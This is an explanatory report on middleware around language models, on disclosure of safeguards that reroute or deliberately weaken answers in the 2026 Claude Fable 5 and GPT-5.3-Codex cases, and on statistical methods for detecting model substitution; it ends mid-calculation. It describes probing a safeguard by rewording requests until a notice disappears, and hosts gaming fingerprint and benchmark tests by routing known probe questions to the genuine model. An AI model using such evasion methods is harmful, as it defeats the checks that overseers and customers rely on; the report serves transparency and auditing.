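# Middleware layers around language models: what they change, what can be verified, and how to describe them

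## What is a middleware layer, and what can it change?

A middleware layer is software between an application and a language model that can read or change what passes in either direction. People who use a chatbot or a coding assistant rarely interact with the model directly. Before a prompt reaches the model, one program may add instructions, another may look up documents and another may strip out card numbers. Before the answer reaches the user, another program may block or edit it. Web developers were writing middleware before language models existed, to handle requests before they reach a server and responses before they reach the browser. Laravel News' *Intercept* introduces a software package that treats prompts the same way, so developers can inspect, rewrite or reject them before they leave the application.

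In this report, middleware surrounds the language model, but some engineers use "LLM middleware" (LLM stands for large language model) to mean middleware that has a model as a component. *SAGAI-MID* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a program that calls a language model to translate data between ordinary web services, e.g. when a weather service switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

### Models, prompts and the wrapped system

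A language model is a neural network that continues text, which it handles as tokens (words or pieces of words). In the standard description, given by Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, the model takes the tokens x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ and computes P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The finished text doesn't show these probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether the model gave a word a probability of 95% or 40%. Only some providers return the probabilities with the answer.

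The prompt is everything the model receives for one answer. The system prompt is the part a developer or provider writes in advance to set the model's role, rules and tone. Programs send prompts through an API (application programming interface), a fixed address and message format that one program uses to call another. The upstream model is the language model that a layer calls, and the operator is whoever runs the layer. The wrapped system, which users interact with, is the upstream model plus every layer around it.

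A short formula captures the arrangement:

y = g(M(f(x)))

A middleware layer can be written as y = g(M(f(x))), where x is what the user submits, f changes the request, M is the upstream model, g changes the answer, and y is what the user sees. A layer that only adds a system prompt p has f(x) = p ⊕ x, where ⊕ means "joined to", and returns the model's answer unchanged, so y = M(p ⊕ x). Wei and colleagues give the same formula, with different letters, for applications that consist of a model and a set of instructions. With n layers, f = fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₁ and g = g₁ ∘ … ∘ gₙ, so the first layer to handle the request is the last to handle the answer.

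### How a developer attaches a layer

Attaching a layer takes very little code. AI SDK is a toolkit for building applications that call language models. Its *Language Model Middleware* documents a function that takes a model and a piece of middleware and returns "a new language model". The developer writes the middleware by filling in up to three functions. The first, transformParams, changes the request before the model receives it, so it is f. The second, wrapGenerate, surrounds the whole call and can change both the request and the result, so it covers f and g. The third does the same for answers that arrive piece by piece. The rest of the program uses the wrapped object exactly as it would use the bare model, so a programmer who reads only the line that makes the call cannot see what surrounds the model.

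LangChain is a framework for agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools in a loop. The software that runs a model as an agent, with its prompts, tools, memory and context management, is called a harness. LangChain's *Custom middleware* lists hooks where a developer can insert code: before and after the whole run, before and after each call to the model, and around each call to the model or to a tool. With several layers, the "before" hooks run from first to last and the "after" hooks from last to first, as in the chained formula.

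The formula oversimplifies in a few ways. A layer wrapped around the model can call it once, repeatedly until a call succeeds, or not at all. One of LangChain's examples ends any conversation that has reached 50 messages by inserting "Conversation limit reached." as a message from the AI, although no model wrote it. A cache also skips the model when it returns a stored answer to a repeated request. M can depend on x, because some layers choose the model. And g often needs a record of what f did, for instance to restore a name that f removed.

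### What goes in and what comes out

A prompt-rewriting layer changes the user's wording before passing it on. In OpenAI's *Image generation*, a developer asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", and a text model revises the prompt before an image model uses it. The revision puts the scarf on the otter, although the request was ambiguous, and adds an unrequested description of both animals as "cute and friendly". OpenAI returns the revised prompt in a labelled field of the response, so the developer can read it, but whether the application's user sees it depends on the application. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, customers who use the image model DALL-E 3 through Azure also receive the revised prompt but cannot turn the rewriting off. ChatGPT rewrites search requests too. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that when ChatGPT uses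 an outside search provider, it typically turns the user's question into one or more targeted queries.

A middleware layer can add instructions by putting text in front of the user's message, leaving the message itself unchanged. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the Claude web, desktop and mobile apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation, and that updates to it do not apply to the API. The same model can therefore behave differently in the app and through the API. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity. Users can't check this directly, because they see only their own messages and the model's replies.

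A retrieval layer adds passages from a document store to a question before sending it to the model. AI SDK's example searches for sources that match the user's last message, then appends them to that message with an instruction to use them. A correct answer may therefore come entirely from the passages rather than from what the model learned in training.

Memory layers add material from earlier conversations. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search* reported that ChatGPT can use saved memories when it rewrites a prompt as a search query, so the same prompt may lead to different searches for different users. Memory layers can also shorten the prompt. LangChain provides a ready-made layer that summarizes the history as a conversation approaches the token limit. The model then works from a shorter conversation than the user sees.

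Redaction replaces personal data in text with placeholders before passing the text on. Products differ in what they treat as personal data and in which direction they scan. The redactor in the Intercept package recognises six types of data, including email addresses, phone numbers and credit cards, but it misses names and postal addresses because it works by matching patterns. By default, LangChain's detector checks what the user writes but not the model's answers or the results of tools. LiteLLM, a gateway through which an organisation can send its model requests, scans in both directions by default, according to LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking* (the initials stand for personal and health information). "Detects personal data" would be a fair description of all these products, but a buyer couldn't learn from it which types of data each one detects or in which direction it scans.

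A router receives requests at one address and forwards them to one of several models or accounts. It may change which model answers without changing the text. LangChain's example sends conversations of more than ten messages to a Claude Sonnet model and shorter ones to the smaller Claude Haiku. LangChain also offers a ready-made component for fallback, which means answering a request with a different model from the one asked for, in this case when the first model fails. Users may or may not be told which model answered.

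Guard layers classify requests or answers and block, edit or redirect the ones they flag. Some use fixed rules and some use a second model. LangChain describes the rules as fast and predictable but likely to miss nuanced violations, and the models as better at subtle cases but slower and more expensive. In Traefik's *LLM Guard*, a guard for network gateways, the operator chooses an outside classifier. The gateway sends the text to the classifier and returns an error instead of the answer if the result meets a set condition. One sample configuration blocks a prompt when the classifier's risk score exceeds 0.7 and only records it when the score is between 0.5 and 0.7. Traefik says the guard's effectiveness depends entirely on the classifier.

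Every guard makes two kinds of error. Its false positive rate is the share of sound items it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of bad items it lets through. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are bad, and that a guard has a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 10%. It catches 90 of the bad requests but also flags 198 of the 9,900 sound ones, so more than two thirds of the requests it flags are sound. Lowering the threshold for flagging a request from 0.7 to 0.5 would catch as many bad requests or more, but it would also flag more sound ones. A vendor who quotes only one of the two rates hasn't given enough information to judge the guard.

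An answer-editing layer takes in the model's text and passes on a changed version. The change can be trivial, as in an AI SDK component that strips formatting marks from structured data so that a program can read it. Another example replaces forbidden words. When the answer arrives piece by piece, a forbidden word can be split across two pieces, so that example holds back each block of text until it is complete. Traefik's chat guards hold back the whole answer when the operator has set rules for responses. A user may see no sign of such a layer except a pause followed by the full answer, which slow hardware could also cause.

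Tool calls are the structured requests a model makes to get software to do something, such as look up a customer. A layer can cut the list of tools on offer, pause a call until a person approves it, or, in LangChain's after-model hook, change the call's parameters before any tool runs. For example, LangChain's *piiRedactionMiddleware*, now marked as deprecated, replaces a social security number with a marker. The model returns a tool call containing the marker, and the layer puts the real number back before the tool runs. LangChain calls this "model provider isolation only", because the number may still appear in saved state, logs, tool results and the final answer. A community add-on for AI SDK gives tool calling to models that lack it by writing the tool descriptions into the prompt as plain text and parsing the reply. The wrapped system can then call tools, though the model itself still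 just produces text in a requested format.

### Who runs the layer, and what they can see

The application's developer, a third party or the model's provider can run any of these layers, and each operator sees different parts of the exchange.

A developer who runs the layers has the fullest view of the user's end, including the user's original words, the request as sent, the reply as received, and the text on the screen. The log in LiteLLM's administration page shows the original text next to the masked text, so this kind of masking hides a name from the provider, but the gateway's operator can still read it. The developer cannot see past the API, and learns of any instructions or filters the provider adds only if the provider discloses them. As a result, the developer may well attribute a filter's refusal to the model.

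A third party, such as a company that hosts a router, sees everything it receives from either side. It has to read text to classify or rewrite it, so it handles the messages unencrypted even when both connections are encrypted.

The model provider can see the request as it arrives, its own middleware, the token probabilities and the model's internals, but not what the application removed beforehand or edited afterwards. When one company makes both the model and the app, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, it can see every step, while the user still sees only their own input and the final reply.

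### One request through four layers

In this invented example, a lamp shop runs a help assistant with four layers. From the user inwards, they are redaction, retrieval, a router and an answer guard. The shop's settings specify a large model.

| Point on the path | Text |
|---|---|
| What the user typed | I'm Maria Keller. The lamp from order 48213 came with a cracked base. Can I get a refund? My address is maria.keller@example.com. |
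| What the model received | I'm NAME_1. The lamp from order 48213 came with a cracked base. Can I get a refund? My address is EMAIL_1. Use this passage to answer: "Customers may return damaged goods for a full refund within 30 days of delivery if they send a photograph." |
| What the model returned | I'm sorry about the lamp, NAME_1. You can have a full refund if you send a photograph within 30 days of delivery. The money will reach you by Friday. |
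| What the user saw | I'm sorry about the lamp, Maria Keller. You can have a full refund if you send a photograph within 30 days of delivery. Our staff will confirm the date of payment. |

The redaction layer replaced the name and email address with placeholders and kept a list matching each placeholder to the original. It left the order number in place because no rule covered it. The retrieval layer found the shop's returns policy and attached one sentence of it to the request. Because the conversation contained only one message, the router treated a small model as sufficient and sent the request there, regardless of the settings. The guard processed the reply first, replacing the sentence about Friday with a stock sentence because it has a rule against promised payment dates. The redaction layer then restored the name.

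Maria Keller could reasonably draw several wrong conclusions from her screen. The model never received her name. The refund rule came from a document, so the answer is not evidence that the model contains any information about returns. The large model named in the shop's settings wasn't used. The last sentence came from a template, and the model's output had included a promise that she never saw.

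The order of the layers also matters. If the shop moved the guard outside the redaction layer, the guard would check the answer with the customer's real name in it, and a rule against personal data in answers might block a greeting that addressed her by name.

### What a claim is about, and what supports it

It is often unclear which part of y = g(M(f(x))) a claim about an AI product concerns. "The answer came from the large model" is about the upstream model, "We remove email addresses before anything leaves our servers" is about a layer, and "Our assistant answers refund questions correctly" is about the wrapped system. Each claim can be true or false regardless of the others. In the lamp shop example, the claim about the model is false, the claim about email addresses is true for this request, and the assistant's answer was correct, largely because of the retrieval layer.

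Observed behaviour can support a claim. Someone sends requests and studies the replies, which needs no permission from the operator. This gives the most direct evidence about the wrapped system, but weaker evidence about its parts, because different choices of f, M and g can give the same y. For example, a tutorial by the vendor WiLine considers a reply that contains a placeholder where a name should be. Either the model received the placeholder and repeated it, or the model received the name and a layer masked the reply. The user sees the same reply in both cases. WiLine's test is to ask for only the first letter of the first name. The output filter lets a single letter pass because it is not personal data, so a correct letter indicates that the model had the real name. Such tests can provide evidence about the parts, but only for the requests tried and at the time they were tried.

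An auditor can learn more by inspecting code or internals, such as the redaction rules, the router's log or, given access to the model, its weights and the values it computes while running. The router's log would show which model the lamp shop's request went to, provided that the log is accurate and complete. Inspection always depends on the examined code or model being the one that serves users.

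Cryptographic or hardware proof addresses that condition. A digital signature lets the recipient check that a message has not changed since the holder of a secret key signed it. Attestation is a signed statement from hardware that identifies the program running in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. Such proof can be very strong, but it covers only the exact statement signed. If Maria Keller received the signed original of the small model's reply, the signature would expose the guard's edit to the sentence about Friday, but it would not show whether the shop pays refunds within 30 days.

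## Are users told when a layer changes their request or answer?

An operator who changes a request or an answer can show a notice on screen, leave a trace that only a programmer will find, describe the practice in a document, or say nothing. Users depend on that choice because they can rarely detect the change from the answer's text. OpenAI and Anthropic both received complaints about this kind of disclosure in 2026, four months apart. Each company had published its policy the day it released the model, but most users still couldn't tell when the policy had affected their work.

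### The invisible safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 publicly on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. The two products differ in their guard layers. For example, when a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer in place of Fable 5.

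At launch, users could see this kind of intervention if their request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic treated requests about frontier model development, i.e. building the most capable language models, differently. Its examples were pretraining pipelines (software for the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of chips for machine learning. For such requests, Anthropic wrote in the card that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model", so the same model would answer, but less well. Anthropic replaced that part of the card two days later, but Willison (2026) had already copied out the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

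Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes two more sentences from the original, in which Anthropic said it expected little change in behaviour beyond the intended one and that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests".

Three requests in ten thousand is very few, and most customers would never have encountered the safeguard. But it would have weakened a much larger share of the requests from the affected organizations, something like 30% if each sent an average amount of traffic, or about 3% if each sent ten times the average.

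Some press accounts were imprecise about what the safeguard did. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says that Fable 5 quietly reroutes requests to a lesser model, which Anthropic had ruled out in the card. This difference affects what users could have detected, because rerouting changes which model answers, and a careful developer can look for that. The safeguard was also separate from the one against distillation, which users could see.

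### How to weaken an answer without changing the model's name

Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness through "methods such as" prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. That wording left open which method it would use and when.

Prompt modification is the f of y = g(M(f(x))). A layer could, for example, add an instruction to keep the answer general.

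A steering vector works inside the model. As a language model processes a token, it represents the token at each stage as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state h. Researchers can run the model on two sets of texts, say careful code and careless code, and subtract the average hidden state for one set from the average for the other. The difference, v, is a direction in the model's internal space. Adding it during the computation,

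h′ = h + αv,

pushes the output towards one of the two sets, and the number α controls how hard. The prompt doesn't change at all.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, and the parameter-efficient kind does so while adjusting only a small quantity of numbers. In the best-known version, low-rank adaptation, the trainer leaves a weight matrix W alone and learns a correction to it:

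W′ = W + BA

B and A are narrow matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A provider can apply such a small correction only to flagged requests.

Steering and fine-tuning change the model itself, so the provider can apply them, but an outside company that reaches the model only through an ordinary text API can't. None of these methods changes the name of the model that answers, and a developer who checked that name would correctly have found "Fable 5".

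Anthropic reports that early prototypes of these interventions caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what it describes as apparent distress. It also reports that the launched version did not increase apparent distress compared with the unsafeguarded model. A user who encountered such a reasoning failure could reasonably have mistaken it for an ordinary error.

### The objections and the reversal

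Critics found the paragraph within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports several different objections. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, so the frontier would still advance and power would become less evenly spread. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that the safeguard would slow science because research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease may include AI work that it would catch. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the "secret sabotage" policy would strengthen the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

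Nathan Lambert, who works on openly released models, called losing access to the best models in this underhand way "appalling". He acknowledged in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the safeguard would affect a small percentage of users, but he was concerned about the few who support AI's "diffusion and understanding" outside the large companies.

Other critics thought Anthropic was entitled to the restriction. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi accepts that a company may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models, even if the motive is partly competitive, but he treats the secrecy as the serious mistake.

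Anthropic had said in the card that it imposed the restriction because it worried about speeding up developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but terms alone do little to stop the people most willing to break them.

Anthropic explained the secrecy when it apologized, in a statement from its developer account that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic now called this "the wrong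 tradeoff" and said users should be able to see the safeguards and the reasons for them.

From that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June to match. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether, which it did not do. Users whose requests fall back get a model that is noticeably weaker at programming. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, Anthropic reports 80% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8.

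### GPT-5.3-Codex and the rerouting to GPT-5.2

OpenAI's earlier case involved a simpler substitution. On 5 February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, and treated it as the first with "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists "routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model" among the safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, gives a vaguer warning that people doing security work "may be impacted by these mitigations".

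The trigger had two stages. A fast classifier checked whether text concerned cybersecurity. If it did, a second model assigned it to a category, ranging from low-risk work with both honest and malicious uses to plainly harmful action. OpenAI also kept a running record of each account's risk. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* names GPT-5.2 as the fallback model and says the company planned to replace account-level checks with request-level checks "in most cases". Under account-level checks, rerouting can affect many requests besides the one that triggered it. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, describes accounts with repeated flags for which OpenAI rerouted all requests until the user verified their identity or the measure expired.

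In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a subscriber reports using GPT-5.3-Codex from the morning of 12 February until, in the afternoon, it became much slower and felt different. According to the post, nothing on the screen explained why. The subscriber switched on Codex's detailed logs and found a response whose model field contained "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". This is one person's account, but the log entry is direct evidence of a different model, which slowness alone is not. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, another user had found the model perhaps three times slower than its predecessor and wondered whether heavy load on launch day was the cause. It may well have been, but the two situations felt much alike to the users.

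When OpenAI wrote its help page, only the newest test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a message about rerouting, and the company promised to add one to all its clients within days. According to text that a user copied into the OpenAI forum thread, API customers would get an error with the code "cyber_policy" if OpenAI suspended their access to the model.

Vaughan reports that by the end of April, Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request. He also quotes a banner that told users their conversations had "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" and that responses "may take longer". Someone who saw only that banner would expect a delay but would not learn that a model other than GPT-5.3-Codex might be answering.

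### Publishing a policy is different from reporting an event

Both companies could truthfully say that they had disclosed what they were doing. A provider discloses a policy when it states, in a system card for example, what it will do under certain conditions. Notice of an event is narrower, because the provider tells one person that it did this to a particular request. Anthropic disclosed its policy in June but withheld notice of the events. OpenAI disclosed its policy in February, and notice of the events was available in a log that few people open.

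Policy disclosure was very useful here. Critics of Fable 5 learned about the safeguard from a 319-page document, not from testing the model, and within two days the company had changed course. Had Anthropic left the paragraph out, outsiders might have taken months to establish that Fable 5 had been made to underperform on purpose, or never managed it. A rule that slightly improved notices but discouraged companies from publishing awkward policies would do more harm than good.

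But users can't tell from a general policy whether a safeguard affected a particular answer. An engineer who had read the whole card on 9 June and then received a poor suggestion about distributed training would still not have known whether the safeguard had produced it. The card has also changed since then. It now describes the visible fallback, and it includes a changelog entry that mentions an earlier version and a section on the "runtime modification" that Anthropic replaced. The original wording and the 0.03% are still available because other people quoted them.

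Event notices can fail in the opposite way, by reporting an event without the rule behind it, as the banner about slow responses did. Sometimes users get neither a notice nor the rule. Goldman recalls that earlier in 2026 Anthropic faced a wave of complaints after it "quietly" rolled out changes to Claude Code, its coding tool, that developers said had made the tool worse.

### Does hiding a safeguard protect it?

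Anthropic's argument for secrecy has some merit, because a visible notice lets an attacker see immediately whether each attempt triggered the layer. The attacker can then reword the request until the notice stops appearing. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge the quality of each answer, which is slower and less certain, particularly when the answer is a plan for a training run that would take weeks to try.

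The safeguard was aimed at people who build language models, who are unusually good at measuring how well a model performs. Such a team could give Fable 5 the same technical problem in plain and disguised forms, run the code it returned, and detect the safeguard from a consistent difference in how well the code worked. A student or small research group would be less likely to have the time or money for such tests, so the secrecy would probably have worked best against the users Anthropic had least reason to worry about.

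Anthropic's own practice is also evidence against the need for secrecy. The cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 were visible from the first day, and the company concluded from internal and external attacks that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". If a visible safeguard can be that strong where a failure could help someone break into computers, it can presumably be strong for questions about training pipelines. The benefit of secrecy was an earlier launch, which Anthropic more or less concedes in its statement by saying that the invisible version let it ship quickly.

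Anthropic warned that with visible interventions, users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A false positive is still easier to live with when the user is told about it, because they can rephrase, use another model or complain. OpenAI asks Codex users to report wrong reroutings through a feedback command so that it can correct them. Anthropic's claim of very few false positives for the invisible version may have been true, but users could not have checked it. They also could not have reported interventions they didn't know about, so Anthropic would have lost one of the ordinary ways of finding out that it was wrong.

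The harm to users who can't tell a restriction from an error depends a lot on who they are. Suppose that Fable 5 gives a bad answer to 10% of difficult technical questions anyway, and that a weakened answer is always bad. For a user with a 0.03% chance of meeting the safeguard, about one bad answer in 330 would be deliberate, and suspicion would nearly always be misplaced. For a team with a 30% chance, the deliberate share is

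0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 81%.

These rates are invented, but the gap between the two cases doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. The first user wastes time suspecting the provider, and the second wastes time debugging advice that the provider made worse. Neither can find out which case they are in.

The harm is greater in evaluations, because testers publish results that other people rely on. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line coding tasks, Anthropic reports 88% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safety refusal triggered a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 for the rest of the task. The 84.3% is therefore a score for the wrapped system, and readers know this only because Anthropic recorded and published the share of fallbacks. If the answers had instead been weakened without notice, an outside tester would have recorded a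 lower score and attributed it to the model.

This was worse because the hidden safeguard limited the model's ability to do AI research, which is one of the things that people worried about rapid AI progress most want to measure. Anthropic assessed that ability on Mythos 5, without the extra safeguards. An independent group with only public access to Fable 5 would have tested it with the safeguard on, and could easily have concluded that the model was less capable than it was. That seems a stronger objection than the inconvenience to any single customer, and the probing argument is no reply to it.

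### Which signals exist, and who receives them

According to the revised card, what a person learns about a fallback after the reversal depends on the product they use. In Anthropic's own apps, the request falls back automatically and the user sees which model answered. The Messages API, the ordinary route for developers, blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but a developer can choose automatic fallback instead. In some other Claude interfaces, fallback is automatic, the developer can't turn it off, and the software emits an event that a program can record.

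| Signal | Who receives it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Notice on screen | Users of the provider's own app | Users of other companies' products, unless the developer adds a notice |
| Model field in the response | Developers who read the response or its log | Changes to the prompt, or to the inside of the same model |
| Refusal reason | Developers whose request the provider blocked | Anyone using the finished product, unless the developer passes it on |
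| Annotated server-side fallback | Developers who chose automatic fallback | The subject that triggered the refusal |
| Evaluation tool's record | Testers, and anyone with whom they share the logs | Readers who see only the final score |

The model field is a short piece of text, returned with the answer, that names the model. It revealed OpenAI's rerouting, and developers can easily check it with a one-line command that Vaughan suggests. He notes that Codex also writes the change of model into its session files. The field would not have revealed the original Fable 5 safeguard, because the model name was accurate. When a layer changes the prompt, the useful thing to return is the changed prompt itself. OpenAI's image service already does this in the labelled field described earlier, so the technique is neither new nor difficult.

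Refusal reasons are useful to programs as well as people. *Fallbacks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), documents how the institute's evaluation tool, Inspect, handles refusals. When a Claude model's classifier declines a request, the API returns what is technically a normal response, with a marker that it ended in a refusal and a category such as "cyber" or "bio", so an unwary tester can miss the refusal. By default, Inspect passes the refusal on for scoring, where it typically gets zero, and UK AISI warns that this is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Testers can set an option that turns each refusal into an error, but if the harness around the model catches errors too broadly, it can suppress this one and continue running.

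With automatic fallback, the second model answers and the response carries an annotation. Inspect stores the model the tester requested, the model that served the request and the number of requests that fell back. It totals the fallbacks for each test item and marks them in its viewer. Once a conversation has fallen back, the provider may send later turns straight to the second model without a new refusal, and Inspect records those turns as fallbacks too.

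The annotation is incomplete because, when the second model serves the request, the API doesn't report which category made the first one decline. Anthropic's categories now include "frontier_llm", so a researcher whose request is blocked outright can learn that the frontier-development safeguard was responsible, but one who chose automatic fallback learns only that Opus 4.8 answered. The bill can be a clue, because for three categories, including "frontier_llm", Anthropic charges for a refused attempt even if the model produced no output. Inspect's cost estimate is too low in these cases because, without the category, it leaves those charges out.

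The option also works only when the developer calls Anthropic's API directly. Inspect ignores it, with a warning, for Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A tester who sends a question to "Claude Fable 5" through Anthropic's API can therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8, while a tester who sends the same question through a cloud service gets a refusal, which may be scored as zero.

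When people use an application built by someone else, the provider notifies the developer. The developer then decides whether to tell the users, where the law leaves that choice open. Every layer in between can also drop or rewrite the signal. The model field is only text, so a reseller that swaps in a cheaper model can fill in whatever name the customer expects.

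## Which model produced the answer?

Model substitution means serving one model under the name of another without saying so, and large price differences make it tempting. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens on OpenRouter, a router that sells access to many companies' models, while GPT-4.1-nano cost 10 cents (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *KBF*). A reseller that sold access to Opus but secretly sent a fifth of its requests to GPT-4.1-nano would cut its input costs by almost a fifth, and most answers would still come from Opus.

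A host can also save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 70 at 8 bits, so the quantized version runs on fewer chips. Serving a quantized version without saying so is also substitution, and it is harder to detect because the answers are so similar to the original's.

### Stating the suspicion as a test

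Suppose that prompts x come from some distribution π. Let P_spec(y | x) be the probability that the named model gives answer y, and P_actual(y | x) the probability that the endpoint gives it, where an endpoint is the address that a customer calls. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ask which of two hypotheses is true:

H₀: P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for all prompts x from π

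H₁: P_actual(y | x) ≠ P_spec(y | x) for some of them

The null hypothesis (H₀) is that the provider uses the model it claims to use. Either that model or a substitute could have written almost any single answer, so an auditor needs many answers to tell them apart. The auditor sets the false positive rate in advance, often at 5%. The power of the test is the share of real substitutions it detects, or one minus the false negative rate.

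The customer cares about the model M, but H₀ concerns the text y that comes out of the wrapped system, y = g(M(f(x))). A host can run the right model and still make H₀ false by adding a system prompt or changing the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, instead treats a provider as honest if the named model could have generated the answers under at least one legitimate configuration. This looser condition is fairer to providers but makes the test harder, because the auditor has to rule out every innocent explanation.

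The auditor also needs a trustworthy sample from the named model. For an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can produce one. For a closed model such as Claude, the sample has to come from the developer's API or from a cloud service that officially offers the model, such as Amazon Bedrock. The auditor can check a reseller against these official services, but has no independent copy of the model for checking the services themselves. The auditor can only compare the official services with one another, or compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones.

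### Asking the model, and recognizing its style

Asking "what model are you?" is unreliable even when nobody is trying to deceive the user. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 open-weight models that gave the wrong name or maker. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind as its maker. These models were probably trained on text about other chatbots or written by them.

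A dishonest host can also make a substituted model give the expected name. Cai and colleagues put "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" in the system prompt of three models from other companies, and far fewer of the answers gave the true identity. A few models occasionally contradicted the instruction. The method can't detect quantization, because the models could identify at most their family and developer. Fewer than 5% of their answers about size or precision were right.

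Style is a better clue. An auditor can collect text from several models and train a classifier to identify which one wrote a new sample. Sun and colleagues had earlier reached about 98% accuracy across different models, and about 80% between larger and smaller models of the same series. In April 2025 Cai and colleagues tried the same approach on quantization. They made two 8-bit versions of each of four models, which had between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and trained classifiers on 10,000 samples from each version, using four text encoders in turn. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.65%, where guessing gives 50%.

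Standard benchmarks didn't help much either. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% at full precision and 77.84% in an 8-bit version. The smaller Llama-3-8B dropped more on a mathematics test, from 20.43% to 15.24%, but an auditor who didn't know the host's temperature setting couldn't have been sure of the cause.

### Questions chosen to tell models apart

Fingerprinting replaces ordinary prompts with questions that different models answer differently. Pasquini and colleagues designed LLMmap for security testers who want to know which model is inside an application before they attack it. The researchers look for questions whose answers differ as much as possible between model versions but change as little as possible when the same version runs with another system prompt, temperature or retrieval layer.

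Questions about the model itself do well by both standards, even when the answer is invented. A model asked "When were you last updated?" may make up a date, but the date tends to be characteristic of that model. Pasquini and colleagues also found that questions that reveal little individually can add a lot in combination, because some distinguish only a particular pair of models or work only when the application retrieves documents.

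LLMmap sends about eight questions, and a trained network identifies the model from the answers. It picked the right version out of 42 more than 95% of the time. A second variant represents each model as a list of numbers and identifies a model by finding the closest list in a database, to which the auditor can add new models.

This can fail in two obvious ways. If the true model isn't in the database, the nearest match will be a different model. And if the questions are public, a dishonest host can recognize them and send them to the genuine model, while sending everyone else's questions to a cheaper one. A host can do the same with benchmark questions.

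### Comparing two piles of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do without special questions. They collect answers to the same prompts from the reference and from the endpoint, and measure how far apart the two distributions are. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are independent answers from the reference P, z and z′ are independent answers from the endpoint Q, and E is the average over many draws. The function k, the kernel, scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are. If the endpoint serves the reference model, answers are as similar across the two piles as within each pile, and the result is zero. (Gao and colleagues define MMD as a squared distance. Other authors write the same quantity as MMD².)

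As a small example, suppose the named model answers a question "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, while the endpoint's figures are 30% and 70%. Let k be 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the named model match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Two from the endpoint match with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.46. So

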